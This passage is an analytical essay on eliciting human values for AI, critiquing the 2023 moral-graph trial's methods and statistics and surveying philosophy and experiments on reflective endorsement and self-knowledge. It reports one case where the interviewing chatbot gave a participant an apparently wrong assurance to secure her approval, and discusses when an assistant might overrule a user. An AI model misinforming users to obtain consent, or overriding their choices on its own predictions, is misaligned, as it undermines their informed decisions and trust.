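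Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people, and they hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from users' chats. An easier check would be to show half of the voters a story in which the narrator changes in the opposite direction. If most of them also said the narrator had become wiser, we would learn something about GPT-4's storytelling from the votes but little about discipline or curiosity.

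### From votes to links

Each participant judged three stories, which the system chose for being close in theme to the participant's own card. That makes at most 1,500 votes, or an average of at most 15 per link, since some votes may have gone to pairs that didn't end up linked. Even if the 500 participants were representative of the country, the few who judged any one link may not have been.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the trial from October 2023, explains when votes became a link. Participants could call the change a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a move to an unrelated concern, or say they weren't sure. (The later paper lists only yes, no and not sure.) The researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. They also dropped it if the answers were too scattered, which they measured by entropy:

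H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of voters who gave each answer. With four possible answers, H runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 2, when the votes split evenly. Suppose 20 people vote on a pair, and 14 see a gain, 1 a loss and 3 an unrelated concern, while 2 aren't sure. H is then about 1.3. If the votes were 8, 1, 6 and 5, H would be about 1.8. Only one person objects in each case, but the second group hasn't agreed on much.

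Of the 71 candidate links with enough votes, the researchers dropped 2 because people disagreed about the direction. The paper's figures differ slightly, with 100 links in the graph and conflicts left unresolved about 4% of the time. Both sets of figures show very little open disagreement, which is surprising for questions like these.

This may be partly because GPT-4 chose which pairs to put to people and then wrote a story in favour of a change. Pairs like curiosity and a healthy family environment, where people might differ about what matters more, produce no link at all, so they can't count as contested. The low figure shows that people agreed on the direction of the changes GPT-4 proposed, which is a narrower finding than agreement about abortion or parenting.

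The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports agreement between Republicans and Democrats. Its evidence includes a search of the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but both judged a third value wiser. One person from each party is enough for a match, so a trial of this size could contain many matches even if the parties disagreed on average. A stronger test would compare the share of Republicans and the share of Democrats who voted for each link.

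### How an indirect vote counts

A developer who wants to train a model on the graph needs to know which cards rank highest in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues rank them with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks high if other pages link to it, and links from high-ranking pages count for more. In a moral graph, links run from the less wise card to the wiser one.

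*Cheering Her Up*, *Practical Help* and Maya's *Hearing What Goes Unsaid* are three invented cards for the context "when a friend may be hiding bad news". Some voters judge *Practical Help* wiser than *Cheering Her Up*, and others judge Maya's card wiser than *Practical Help*, but nobody compares Maya's card with *Cheering Her Up*.

In one common version of PageRank, with its customary settings, each card's score is

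score = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ (score of a card that links to it ÷ number of links leaving that card).

*Cheering Her Up* receives no links, so its score is 0.15. *Practical Help* gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.278, and Maya's card gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.278, or about 0.386.

| Card | Links received | Score | Score if the first vote had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheering Her Up* | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
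| *Practical Help* | 1 | 0.278 | 0.150 |
| *Hearing What Goes Unsaid* | 1 | 0.386 | 0.278 |

If we only counted links, the last two cards would tie. PageRank puts Maya's card first. The card gains about 0.108 (last column) from people who never saw it but voted for *Practical Help*, because PageRank passes part of that card's score on to Maya's.

Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. A worldwide vote would elect somebody famous, but if everyone names the best person they know, and those people do the same, the chain may lead to someone most voters have never heard of.

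This works only if wisdom carries over from one link to the next, and group judgements don't always do that. Suppose there are three voters:

- Ann ranks Maya's card first, then *Practical Help*, then *Cheering Her Up*.
- Ben ranks *Practical Help* first, then *Cheering Her Up*, then Maya's card.
- Cal ranks *Cheering Her Up* first, then Maya's card, then *Practical Help*.

Ann and Ben put *Practical Help* above *Cheering Her Up*, and Ann and Cal put Maya's card above *Practical Help*. Both links have a majority, so PageRank puts Maya's card at the top. But Ben and Cal both think *Cheering Her Up* is wiser than Maya's card. If anyone had asked them, the graph would have contained a cycle, in which a majority puts each card above the one before it and the first card above the last.

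Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their data, ignored its links, and described the graph as coherent. But a cycle can appear only where people have compared enough of the pairs. With 100 links among 85 cards, the average card had fewer than two and a half links, so most of the comparisons that might have exposed a cycle were never made. Klingefjord and colleagues say that more research is needed on their assumption that wisdom carries over from one link to the next. They suspect that where cycles exist, the question is about who wins and who loses, and they suggest using separate models for different groups, or an ordinary vote.

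### What participants thought of the process

According to the paper's abstract, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The follow-up survey asked, among other things, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" People answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. Separately, 95% of participants said that a merged card represented them well, and the researchers think they could raise this to 99%. (Accepting a card is weaker evidence than it seems that the card is accurate, as a later section explains.)

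They also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. People whose first messages were more ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, so there was no sign that they thought the interviewer had tried to convert them.

About 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and about 75% had gained respect for other participants. The summary of the institute's report describes the second figure as respect for "those across the political divide". That goes further than the question, which, according to the report, was about other participants in general. Someone who reads a stranger's card about igniting curiosity may well respect them more without knowing how they vote.

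One published transcript raises some doubt about what people were agreeing to. A participant who chose the abortion question first wrote that abortion would be murder. The interview led to a card called *Religious Adherence*, about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considers a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She eventually said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

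That condition doesn't appear on the printed card. The assurance also seems to have been wrong, since the institute wanted the graph to guide a single model for people of every faith and party. This is one conversation out of hundreds, but the researchers published it as an example of the interview working, and her approval depended partly on that assurance about how they would use her card.

### Two questions behind one 89%

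Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own card with two of its neighbours in the graph, one that voters had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. According to the paper's main text, they asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed.

An appendix gives the same 89% as the result of a different question. According to the appendix, 89% of people whose card had lost to a wiser one said, when asked, that they endorsed the winner over their own. The appendix refers back to the section of the main text that describes the question about fairness.

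These two questions measure different things. The participant who wrote *Religious Adherence* might have thought it fair, given how others voted, that a card about personal conscience beat hers, and still believed that hers was right. Also, one question covered all participants, while the other covered only those whose card had lost.

Several of the paper's larger claims depend on the stronger version. One is that people who arrive with slogans come to prefer less ideological values. Another is that people can recognise moral reasoning that is better than their own, so Klingefjord and colleagues hope humans could check the moral reasoning of a far more intelligent AI. They also cite this part of the survey to support letting wisdom carry over from link to link. If participants answered the question in the main text, 89% of them thought the procedure had treated their card fairly, which is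 a good result for a voting method but much weaker support for the other claims.

### The comparison with Pol.is

High approval of a method is stronger evidence in its favor if people approve less of an alternative. Klingefjord and colleagues compared their process with Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used public input to write principles for a language model. Participants used Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The principles came from the statements with the broadest support across different groups.

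For comparison, the researchers ran Pol.is twice, each time with a representative US sample of 300 people. The first run repeated Anthropic's question, which asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, and began with 25 of the original statements. The second asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and began with the first 25 replies that people had typed in the main trial. The moral graph process scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant, such as whether participants trusted it.

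All three groups came from the same country and had a similar make-up, so differences in age or party probably don't explain the result. The second run also addresses the possibility that people just find a specific moral question more engaging than a general one about rules.

But the two methods differ in many other ways. In the main trial, people talked privately with a chatbot that thanked them and asked about their past. On Pol.is, people mostly vote on one-line statements by strangers. People often like being listened to, regardless of what the listener records. Participants in the main trial could also choose among three topics, while those on Pol.is were assigned one. The second Pol.is run also started with people's unedited first thoughts, which the chatbot interview was meant to improve.

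The comparison therefore supports the whole package over Pol.is, but it doesn't show whether the cards or the graph contributed. To test the cards, researchers could give everyone the same interview, then write up half of the results as cards and half as ordinary paragraphs. If people felt equally well represented by both, that would suggest the benefit came from the interview rather than the cards.

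The researchers acknowledge that they also left some parts of legitimacy unmeasured. They didn't ask whether people thought the right group had taken part. Participants also couldn't judge how a model trained on the graph behaves, because none existed. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Do the cards carry over to other questions?

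A card that is useful only for one girl's message about abortion would be little help with the millions of other messages ChatGPT receives, so the researchers tested whether cards carried over to other scenarios. They showed each participant six cards, some from interviews about the scenario the participant had picked and some from interviews about the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the participant's own scenario. Participants selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time.

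Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply beyond the questions that produced them. For example, a card from the parenting interviews about helping someone think through a hard decision could well suit the girl considering an abortion.

The figures would look the same if people could barely tell the cards apart. At a selection rate of 38%, a person shown six cards selects two or three. Someone in a hurry who ticked two or three pleasant-sounding cards would show no preference for their own scenario either. Most of the cards do sound pleasant, since they describe things hardly anyone objects to, such as a chatbot that encourages reflection.

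The way the system picked the six cards also made a tie more likely. It collected 12 cards that had done well in earlier votes and 12 recent ones, then showed the six closest in meaning to the participant's own card. A card from the weapons question could appear only if it resembled something the participant had said about, for example, abortion. So the test shows that popular or recent cards from other scenarios can be acceptable when a system picks the most similar ones, but not how an average card would do.

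Statistical noise is a smaller problem, but the near-perfect tie is partly luck. If all 500 people saw six cards each, and half the cards came from other scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a real gap of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

This result is also in some tension with the case for having cards at all. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values depend heavily on context and that written constitutions are too vague. If cards about the Capitol riot suit a question about abortion just as well as cards about abortion do, the cards may be rather vague too. They could reply that their contexts, such as "when advising someone in distress", cut across topics. That reply is fair, but the test can't confirm it because it compared topics rather than contexts of this kind.

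The trial would have been much more informative if it had included a card that clearly didn't belong, such as one about keeping customers loyal. If participants had selected that card 5% of the time and the others 38% of the time, we would know that they were reading the cards and could reject one.

### One card that climbed

Klingefjord and colleagues also hope their method brings out expertise without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts are. They tested this on the abortion question, counting women who had considered an abortion as experts. A language model searched the interviews and found 60 people who had mentioned considering one. Together they had produced 20 different cards. The most common, *Informed Autonomy*, came up in about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%). As the researchers added more participants' votes, this card rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped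 slightly when they simply counted votes.

This is what the indirect votes are supposed to achieve, and it is encouraging that a simple count didn't do the same. But the result is for only one card on one question. About 47 of the 60 interviews led to one of the other 19 cards, and the paper doesn't report whether those rose or fell. Cards that had nothing to do with experience may have risen just as far. The researchers could check this by comparing the average rise of cards from experienced people with that of cards from everyone else.

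Choosing *Informed Autonomy* to represent the experts also hides a disagreement among them. The participant behind *Religious Adherence* told the interviewer that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, so she also seems to be an expert by the researchers' definition. Her card lost its part of the graph to *Faith-anchored personal growth*, under which ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. The paper presents this as the process reducing ideology, but it could equally be a case of someone with relevant experience losing to people without it.

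### What has happened since 2023

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the trial by another team, no trial outside the United States, and no model trained on participants' votes.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They don't know how the process would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Fifteen minutes is a lot to ask of people, and the interviews cost money to run, an expense Pol.is avoids. Since the graph contains only human values, it may not help much in situations where no human has yet become wise. They also said they didn't yet know whether people would prefer a model trained on the graph.

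The Meaning Alignment Institute had planned to fill some of the gaps. Its 2023 report proposed a $50,000 project to build a graph with participants from around the world and 100 scenarios instead of 3. The institute then wanted to train a version of ChatGPT on the result and see whether people considered it wise. In *Wise AI*, a request for funding, Klingefjord promised a trained open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, with paid workers to evaluate the model. His final report on the grant contains no results. In it, he wrote that the money had come from other sources and referred readers to the institute's newsletter.

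The Meaning Alignment Institute lists as work in progress a large "synthetic" moral graph, which a language model generates without asking people. In 2024 the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model that came out of similar work. To train it, the developers generated questions and had a language model work out what to pay attention to in each situation and write a reply. The finished model marks which parts of its answer come from which of these "attentional policies", so users can see the stated basis for those parts. But the training that the developers describe did not use the 500 Americans' votes, and they published neither a paper nor a user test with the model.

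The Meaning Alignment Institute also wrote code for comparing models. According to its *Wise AI* page, the code compares two ways of responding to a moral situation and automatically evaluates which is wiser. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves out the people whose judgement the moral graph was meant to collect.

By the summer of 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute had shifted its newsletter to economic institutions and was using it to find testers for a social app. When Edelman and colleagues argued for structured models of values that December, they again used the 2023 trial as their example. Other researchers have adopted the term "moral graph" without repeating the trial. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) proposes a "moral graph" method as part of a system for fitting an AI model to one person. Its user studies tested an interface in which people choose between two options,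 which is much closer to an ordinary preference survey than to an interview about what someone pays attention to.

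## What it means to endorse a value on reflection

Voters in the 2023 trial judged whether a stranger in a story had become wiser. Many philosophers would ask Maya a similar question about herself, which is what she would approve of after better information, more time or more careful reasoning. If that is the standard, her viewing log and her survey answer are both only evidence of what she would approve of. Either can mislead, and an assistant that finds them in conflict doesn't have to pick one as the truth.

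This fits how people talk about their mistakes. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that job" means that she was wrong about what she wanted, even though she chose the job and said she wanted it. But nobody can observe what Maya would approve of after ideal reflection. The idea is only useful with an account of what reflection involves, and philosophers have given quite different ones.

### Advice from a better-informed self

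Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Roughly, Railton holds that something is good for Lonnie if Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek it. Here, Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids instead of milk.

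The adviser has to say what he would want if he were about to step into Lonnie's place, which may differ from what he wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a guidebook because he already knows everything in it, but he may well want Lonnie to read one.

In Railton's theory, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, not because the adviser approves of them. The adviser takes all those facts into account. Railton compares him to someone who knows enough physics to judge that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physics makes the judgement correct. Railton also expects people to fare better when their wants match their interests. For example, another dehydrated traveller, Tad, wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. So how Maya feels after a call is evidence, along with what she chose and what she said.

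A doctor could also have told Lonnie to skip the milk, but Railton makes the adviser a version of Lonnie so that the advice stays connected to what motivates him. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of this connection by asking why anyone would care about their own good if it had nothing to do with their motivations.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

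*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. He calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone. It is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

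Yudkowsky therefore changes more about the person than Railton does. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he is protecting others. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

These predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky suggests keeping track of three things. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. If spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants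 a young AI to stop and call a programmer rather than guess.

He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them, and the essay contains no procedure anyone could run. But an assistant with much smaller responsibilities could still use them to track how far it has moved from anything Maya said.

### Starting from the values she has

In the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's value fulfilment theory, which does not rely on an all-knowing adviser, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her own values over time. Those values should suit her emotions and desires as well as her considered judgement, and she should be able to pursue them together. A medical student who admires surgeons but faints at the sight of blood has a reason to rethink her plans, even if she knows every fact about surgery.

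Charles Taylor's approach, which Klingefjord and colleagues used to define "wiser" in the moral graph, needs even less idealisation. It compares only two positions, and a person has reason to move from one to the other if she can see the move as a gain from where she stands. She doesn't need to know where a long series of such moves would end.

Taylor's question has a big advantage over asking a person what she would want if she knew everything, because she can actually answer it. But she could approve each of twenty small changes and end up with values she would have rejected at the start, and a skilled persuader could make every change look like a gain. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. Her approval of a change isn't enough to tell which kind it is unless she also knows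 how it came about.

### Four answers for Maya

Suppose long calls make Maya impatient. She would like to be a more patient person, but ten years of trying have hardly changed her.

Railton's adviser, Maya-Plus, can see that the next attempt will fail too and that Maya will snap at her friend after half an hour. Maya-Plus might therefore want Maya to make one short call a week. Yudkowsky would give weight to Maya's wish to be more patient, even if she never becomes so. A patient Maya would want the long calls, so her extrapolated volition leans towards them, though the patient Maya differs somewhat from the actual Maya, who has to make the calls.

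Tiberius would allow the ideal itself to change. After ten years, patient listening on the phone may not suit Maya, and she could look after the friendship on Saturday walks, where silences bother her less. With Taylor's approach, the assistant would start from something Maya has just noticed, such as that she fills the pauses in a call because she fears bad news. She can already see that waiting would be better. From that, the assistant can work out what to suggest for the next call, but not how many calls to plan.

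All four answers start from the same facts about Maya but hold different parts of her fixed. If the assistant keeps her character as it is, she will probably recognise the advice as her own, but the advice can't correct much in her. If the assistant starts from the person she would like to be, it can correct a great deal, but it may plan evenings that would suit that person and not Maya.

### Can one adviser know enough?

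Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach that relies on fully informed preferences unworkable. Connie Rosati raised related doubts a year later. One of their main arguments against a single adviser runs roughly as follows:

1. What is best for Maya depends on how a fully informed Maya would rank the lives open to her.
2. To rank two lives fairly, she must know what each is like from the inside.
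3. Some lives feel as they do only to people who haven't experienced the alternatives.
4. So no one person can know all the lives from the inside at once.
5. So nobody is in a position to make the ranking.

For example, part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be never having seriously pictured another way to live, and someone who also remembers twenty years as a nightclub singer can't have that. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

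A defender of the theory could let the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember a believer's certainty without sharing it. Her reaction would depend on her temperament at that moment, and the defender would have to specify which temperament is right.

The best reply is to ask the adviser for less, since to plan her day Maya doesn't need a ranking of every life she could lead. Railton points out that we can say fairly definitely how a small change in belief would change what we want. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton hoped to reach the fully informed adviser through a long series of such changes, provided that the order of learning made no difference in the end, which he admitted was a big "if". If the order does matter, there may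 be no single Maya-Plus, but we can still say what Lonnie would want if he knew about the milk. The adviser is therefore still useful for most of what an assistant does, though not for a decision as large as joining a convent.

Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has experienced a thousand lives might find friendship rather trivial, and it isn't obvious why Maya should defer to her. Rosati (1995) wonders whether we can evaluate our options from outside the lives they offer.

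Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her present motivations and so leaves no proper room for ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals can count among those motivations. Maya's wish to be patient would then help shape her adviser's advice. This is a good answer to the complaint about ideals, but it doesn't settle how much a wish should count after ten years of failure.

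### When the experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a problem that arises even with only two options. Some experiences give people knowledge they couldn't have gained any other way and also change what they care about. Paul calls these experiences transformative, and her best-known example is having a first child. Suppose a woman tries to decide whether to have a child by asking which future she would value more. Beforehand, she can't know what being a parent will be like for her. Afterwards she can judge, but by different standards, which having the child helped to produce. If she stays childless, her standards may develop in another direction. Each future self might sincerely endorse her own life, in which case she can't use later endorsement to decide what to do now.

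She could ask other parents, and their reports are surely some evidence. But their average experience may not apply to her, and they judge it by standards that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests treating the decision partly as a choice about whether to discover who one would become. Some people may decide that way, but an assistant can't use it to make a prediction.

Agnes Callard's work on aspiration offers a better reply for many cases. People often work towards a value that they only dimly understand. A student might take a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She knows that her reasons for attending are incomplete, and she expects to understand them better as she learns. Because she has been trying to acquire her later standards, her later approval has some connection to what she wanted at the start.

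If Maya is trying to become a better listener, the assistant can reasonably give weight to what she would think after some practice. Callard's reply doesn't help with changes the person wasn't aiming for. Someone who moves to a city for work and comes to care about status never aspired to that, even if she is now happy with it. A person can also aspire to be a parent and be badly wrong about what it involves.

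### Showing people a contradiction

Researchers can't run experiments with fully informed people, so they approximate reflection. Railton warned that merely reflecting on a preference tends to change the one a person expresses, so any such method also changes what it is meant to measure.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory study in which people could see where their choices conflicted with principles they had accepted. The principles were six rules from the theory of rational choice. One is that removing an option a person didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. For example, if she chooses a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, she should still choose it when the $7 gamble is removed.

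The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided whether to have each rule applied to their choices or to choose for themselves. They then chose among gambles where people in earlier studies had broken these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had picked, and could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would switch the person above to the $6 gamble.

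Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. Accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be chance. When they saw the conflicts, they responded like this:

| Response | Conflicts with a real rule (468) | Conflicts with an opposite rule (124) |
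|---|---|---|
| Changed the gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The comparison with the opposite rules supports this conclusion, since people who only wanted to please the experimenters should have treated both kinds of rule alike.

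Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of 500 people tested only one rule, about mixtures of gambles, which they consider arguably the most complex of the six. People changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. For this rule, at least, a revision is poor evidence that someone endorses the result.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data for each rule separately. They found the expected pattern for only two, the rule about removing an option and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In their own experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the pattern for the rule about removing an option, but the effect was smaller. The results for the other four rules are less conclusive than they look because some of the comparisons relied on very few cases. For example,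 participants had only seven conflicts with the opposite of the rule that people should repeat their choices.

A different design produced nearly the reverse result. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the opposite rules, which might have made the real ones look good by contrast. They let people review all their choices related to a rule, including those that didn't conflict with it. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

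| Chance | First gamble pays | Second gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. By one of the rules, everyone should take the first. But someone who takes it has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that the other gamble would have paid €30, and she may prefer to avoid that regret. Among the rule violations that Herweg and colleagues could interpret clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

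Neither experiment gives a general rate of mistakes, since both teams chose gambles likely to produce violations. Together they suggest that what people endorse on reflection depends on which reasons they are considering. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants a rule and the choices that broke it, while Herweg and colleagues made it easier to see why someone might want to break it.

This method also measures consistency better than endorsement. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with hypothetical retirement investments, and the 596 students surveyed became more consistent with almost all of the principles. But Maya could make her week consistent either by calling her friend or by admitting that she prefers videos, and seeing the contradiction gives her no new experience of either. She might also leave the contradiction unresolved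 because she is tired, and the assistant shouldn't mistake that for approval.

### Talking it over and asking again

Deliberation with others can supply reasons that a person wouldn't think of alone. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Yudkowsky included "grown up farther together" in his definition for a similar reason. He didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

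Maya's sister might point out that Maya is always in a good mood after a call, which neither the log nor the survey shows. But the sister may also think that Maya neglects the family, and say so forcefully. People in groups defer to confident speakers and avoid admitting unpopular wishes. A different group might have led Maya to a different conclusion, and we would need to compare several groups to find out how much the group influenced her answer.

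Asking again after a delay is easier. If Maya says on Tuesday night that she wants to cancel all her calls, and says the same two weeks later, she wasn't just in a bad mood. Researchers have also asked people to rate an AI's advice again some time after receiving it, as a later section describes. A delay can't show how Maya would have felt if she had spent those evenings differently. If she has made no calls for a month, she may have got used to it, or forgotten what she liked about them. Her values may also have changed, so a different answer doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong.

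An assistant could fill some of these gaps by combining the methods. Maya could try two weeks with calls and two without, writing a short note each night, and read all the notes before deciding.

### When may a system overrule her?

Suppose the assistant predicts that on Sunday Maya will be glad if it makes her call tonight, but tonight she says no. Even a correct prediction wouldn't settle what the assistant should do. Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do if it knows that Fred has chosen box A and the diamond is in box B: tell him, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. Several of these get Fred the diamond, but he makes the choice himself, knowing the facts, only if the helper tells him or shows him.

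For dealings between people, Yudkowsky proposes that a helper shouldn't act on a prediction that goes beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents with children. He also doesn't think the same rule suits a genie, since explaining to Fred why his wish is deadly and then granting it anyway wouldn't help him.

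Maya's assistant is much closer to the friend than to the genie. It can almost always ask her, and if she already knows what it knows, its prediction gives it no better claim to decide. The case for acting before asking is strongest when she is mistaken about a plain fact, the harm would be serious and there is no time to tell her. If she is about to take a medicine she doesn't know she is allergic to, the assistant should try to stop her. If she asks for milk while dehydrated, it should tell her she is dehydrated, then order the milk if she still wants it.

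A simple calculation shows how confident the assistant would need to be. Let g be the benefit of overruling Maya when the prediction is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Overruling her does more good than harm on average only if

p > l/(g + l).

If wrongly taking away Maya's evening does four times as much harm as rightly rescuing it does good, then p, the probability that the assistant's prediction is right, must exceed 80%. The threshold should be even higher, because being overruled is bad for Maya even when the prediction is right, and because the alternative is a reminder, which might achieve most of the benefit with hardly any of the loss.

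Yudkowsky also thinks a distant or uncertain prediction can more easily justify preventing something than bringing something about, and that ruling out a narrow set of outcomes takes less agreement than ruling out a broad one. If Maya writes her friend a furious message at midnight, the assistant could hold it for ten minutes and ask whether she still wants to send it, but it shouldn't send a kinder message instead. Blocking her videos every night would control most of her free time, even though it may sound like mere prevention.

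She could ask for such a block herself by telling the assistant at six o'clock to stop the videos at ten and ignore her protests until morning. She should be able to end the arrangement the next day, when she is neither making plans nor watching a clip.

Without such an arrangement, Maya's later gratitude is weak support for overruling her. If the assistant blocked the videos for a year, she might well come to approve, just as the parents Paul describes come to approve of parenthood. But the assistant would have helped to produce that approval. Her agreement beforehand would be better evidence, provided she knew what the assistant planned to do and how it might change her.

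## Whether people can report what guides their choices

This reflection has to start from an account of how Maya chooses now, which a values card should supply. Her card lists the pauses, missing subjects and changes of voice that she says she listens for when her friend calls. But she may decide whether to ask a delicate question by how tired she is, or by whether her friend has just laughed, without knowing it.

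Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how much people know about what guides their choices. The more famous experiments support the sceptics. Recent work suggests that people know more than the sceptics thought, but mostly about choices much simpler than what to say to a friend.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they chose something, people come up with a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

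In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying to test the influence of smell. They suggest that shoppers may look along a row and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

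In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions. For example, the pair "ocean" and "moon" was expected to make them more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. People also reported influences that weren't there. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but on average the noise had lowered none of the ratings.

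Nisbett and Wilson's most important evidence for cards comes from a comparison with outsiders. Women read the file of a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five details, including how attractive she was and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such details would affect them. These are the correlations:

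| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where most people agree about what should count, but the outsiders guessed just as accurately. For the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

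That is a good standard for values cards. If Maya's sister could have written the same card about anyone who likes their friends, the interview has revealed very little about Maya.

### Could the students have been right?

If 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after memorising the word pair, about 10 of them would have said it anyway. Those 10 may have been right when they gave their mothers as the reason. The experiment shows that the word pairs influenced the group, but not which students they influenced, so it can't show which explanations were false.

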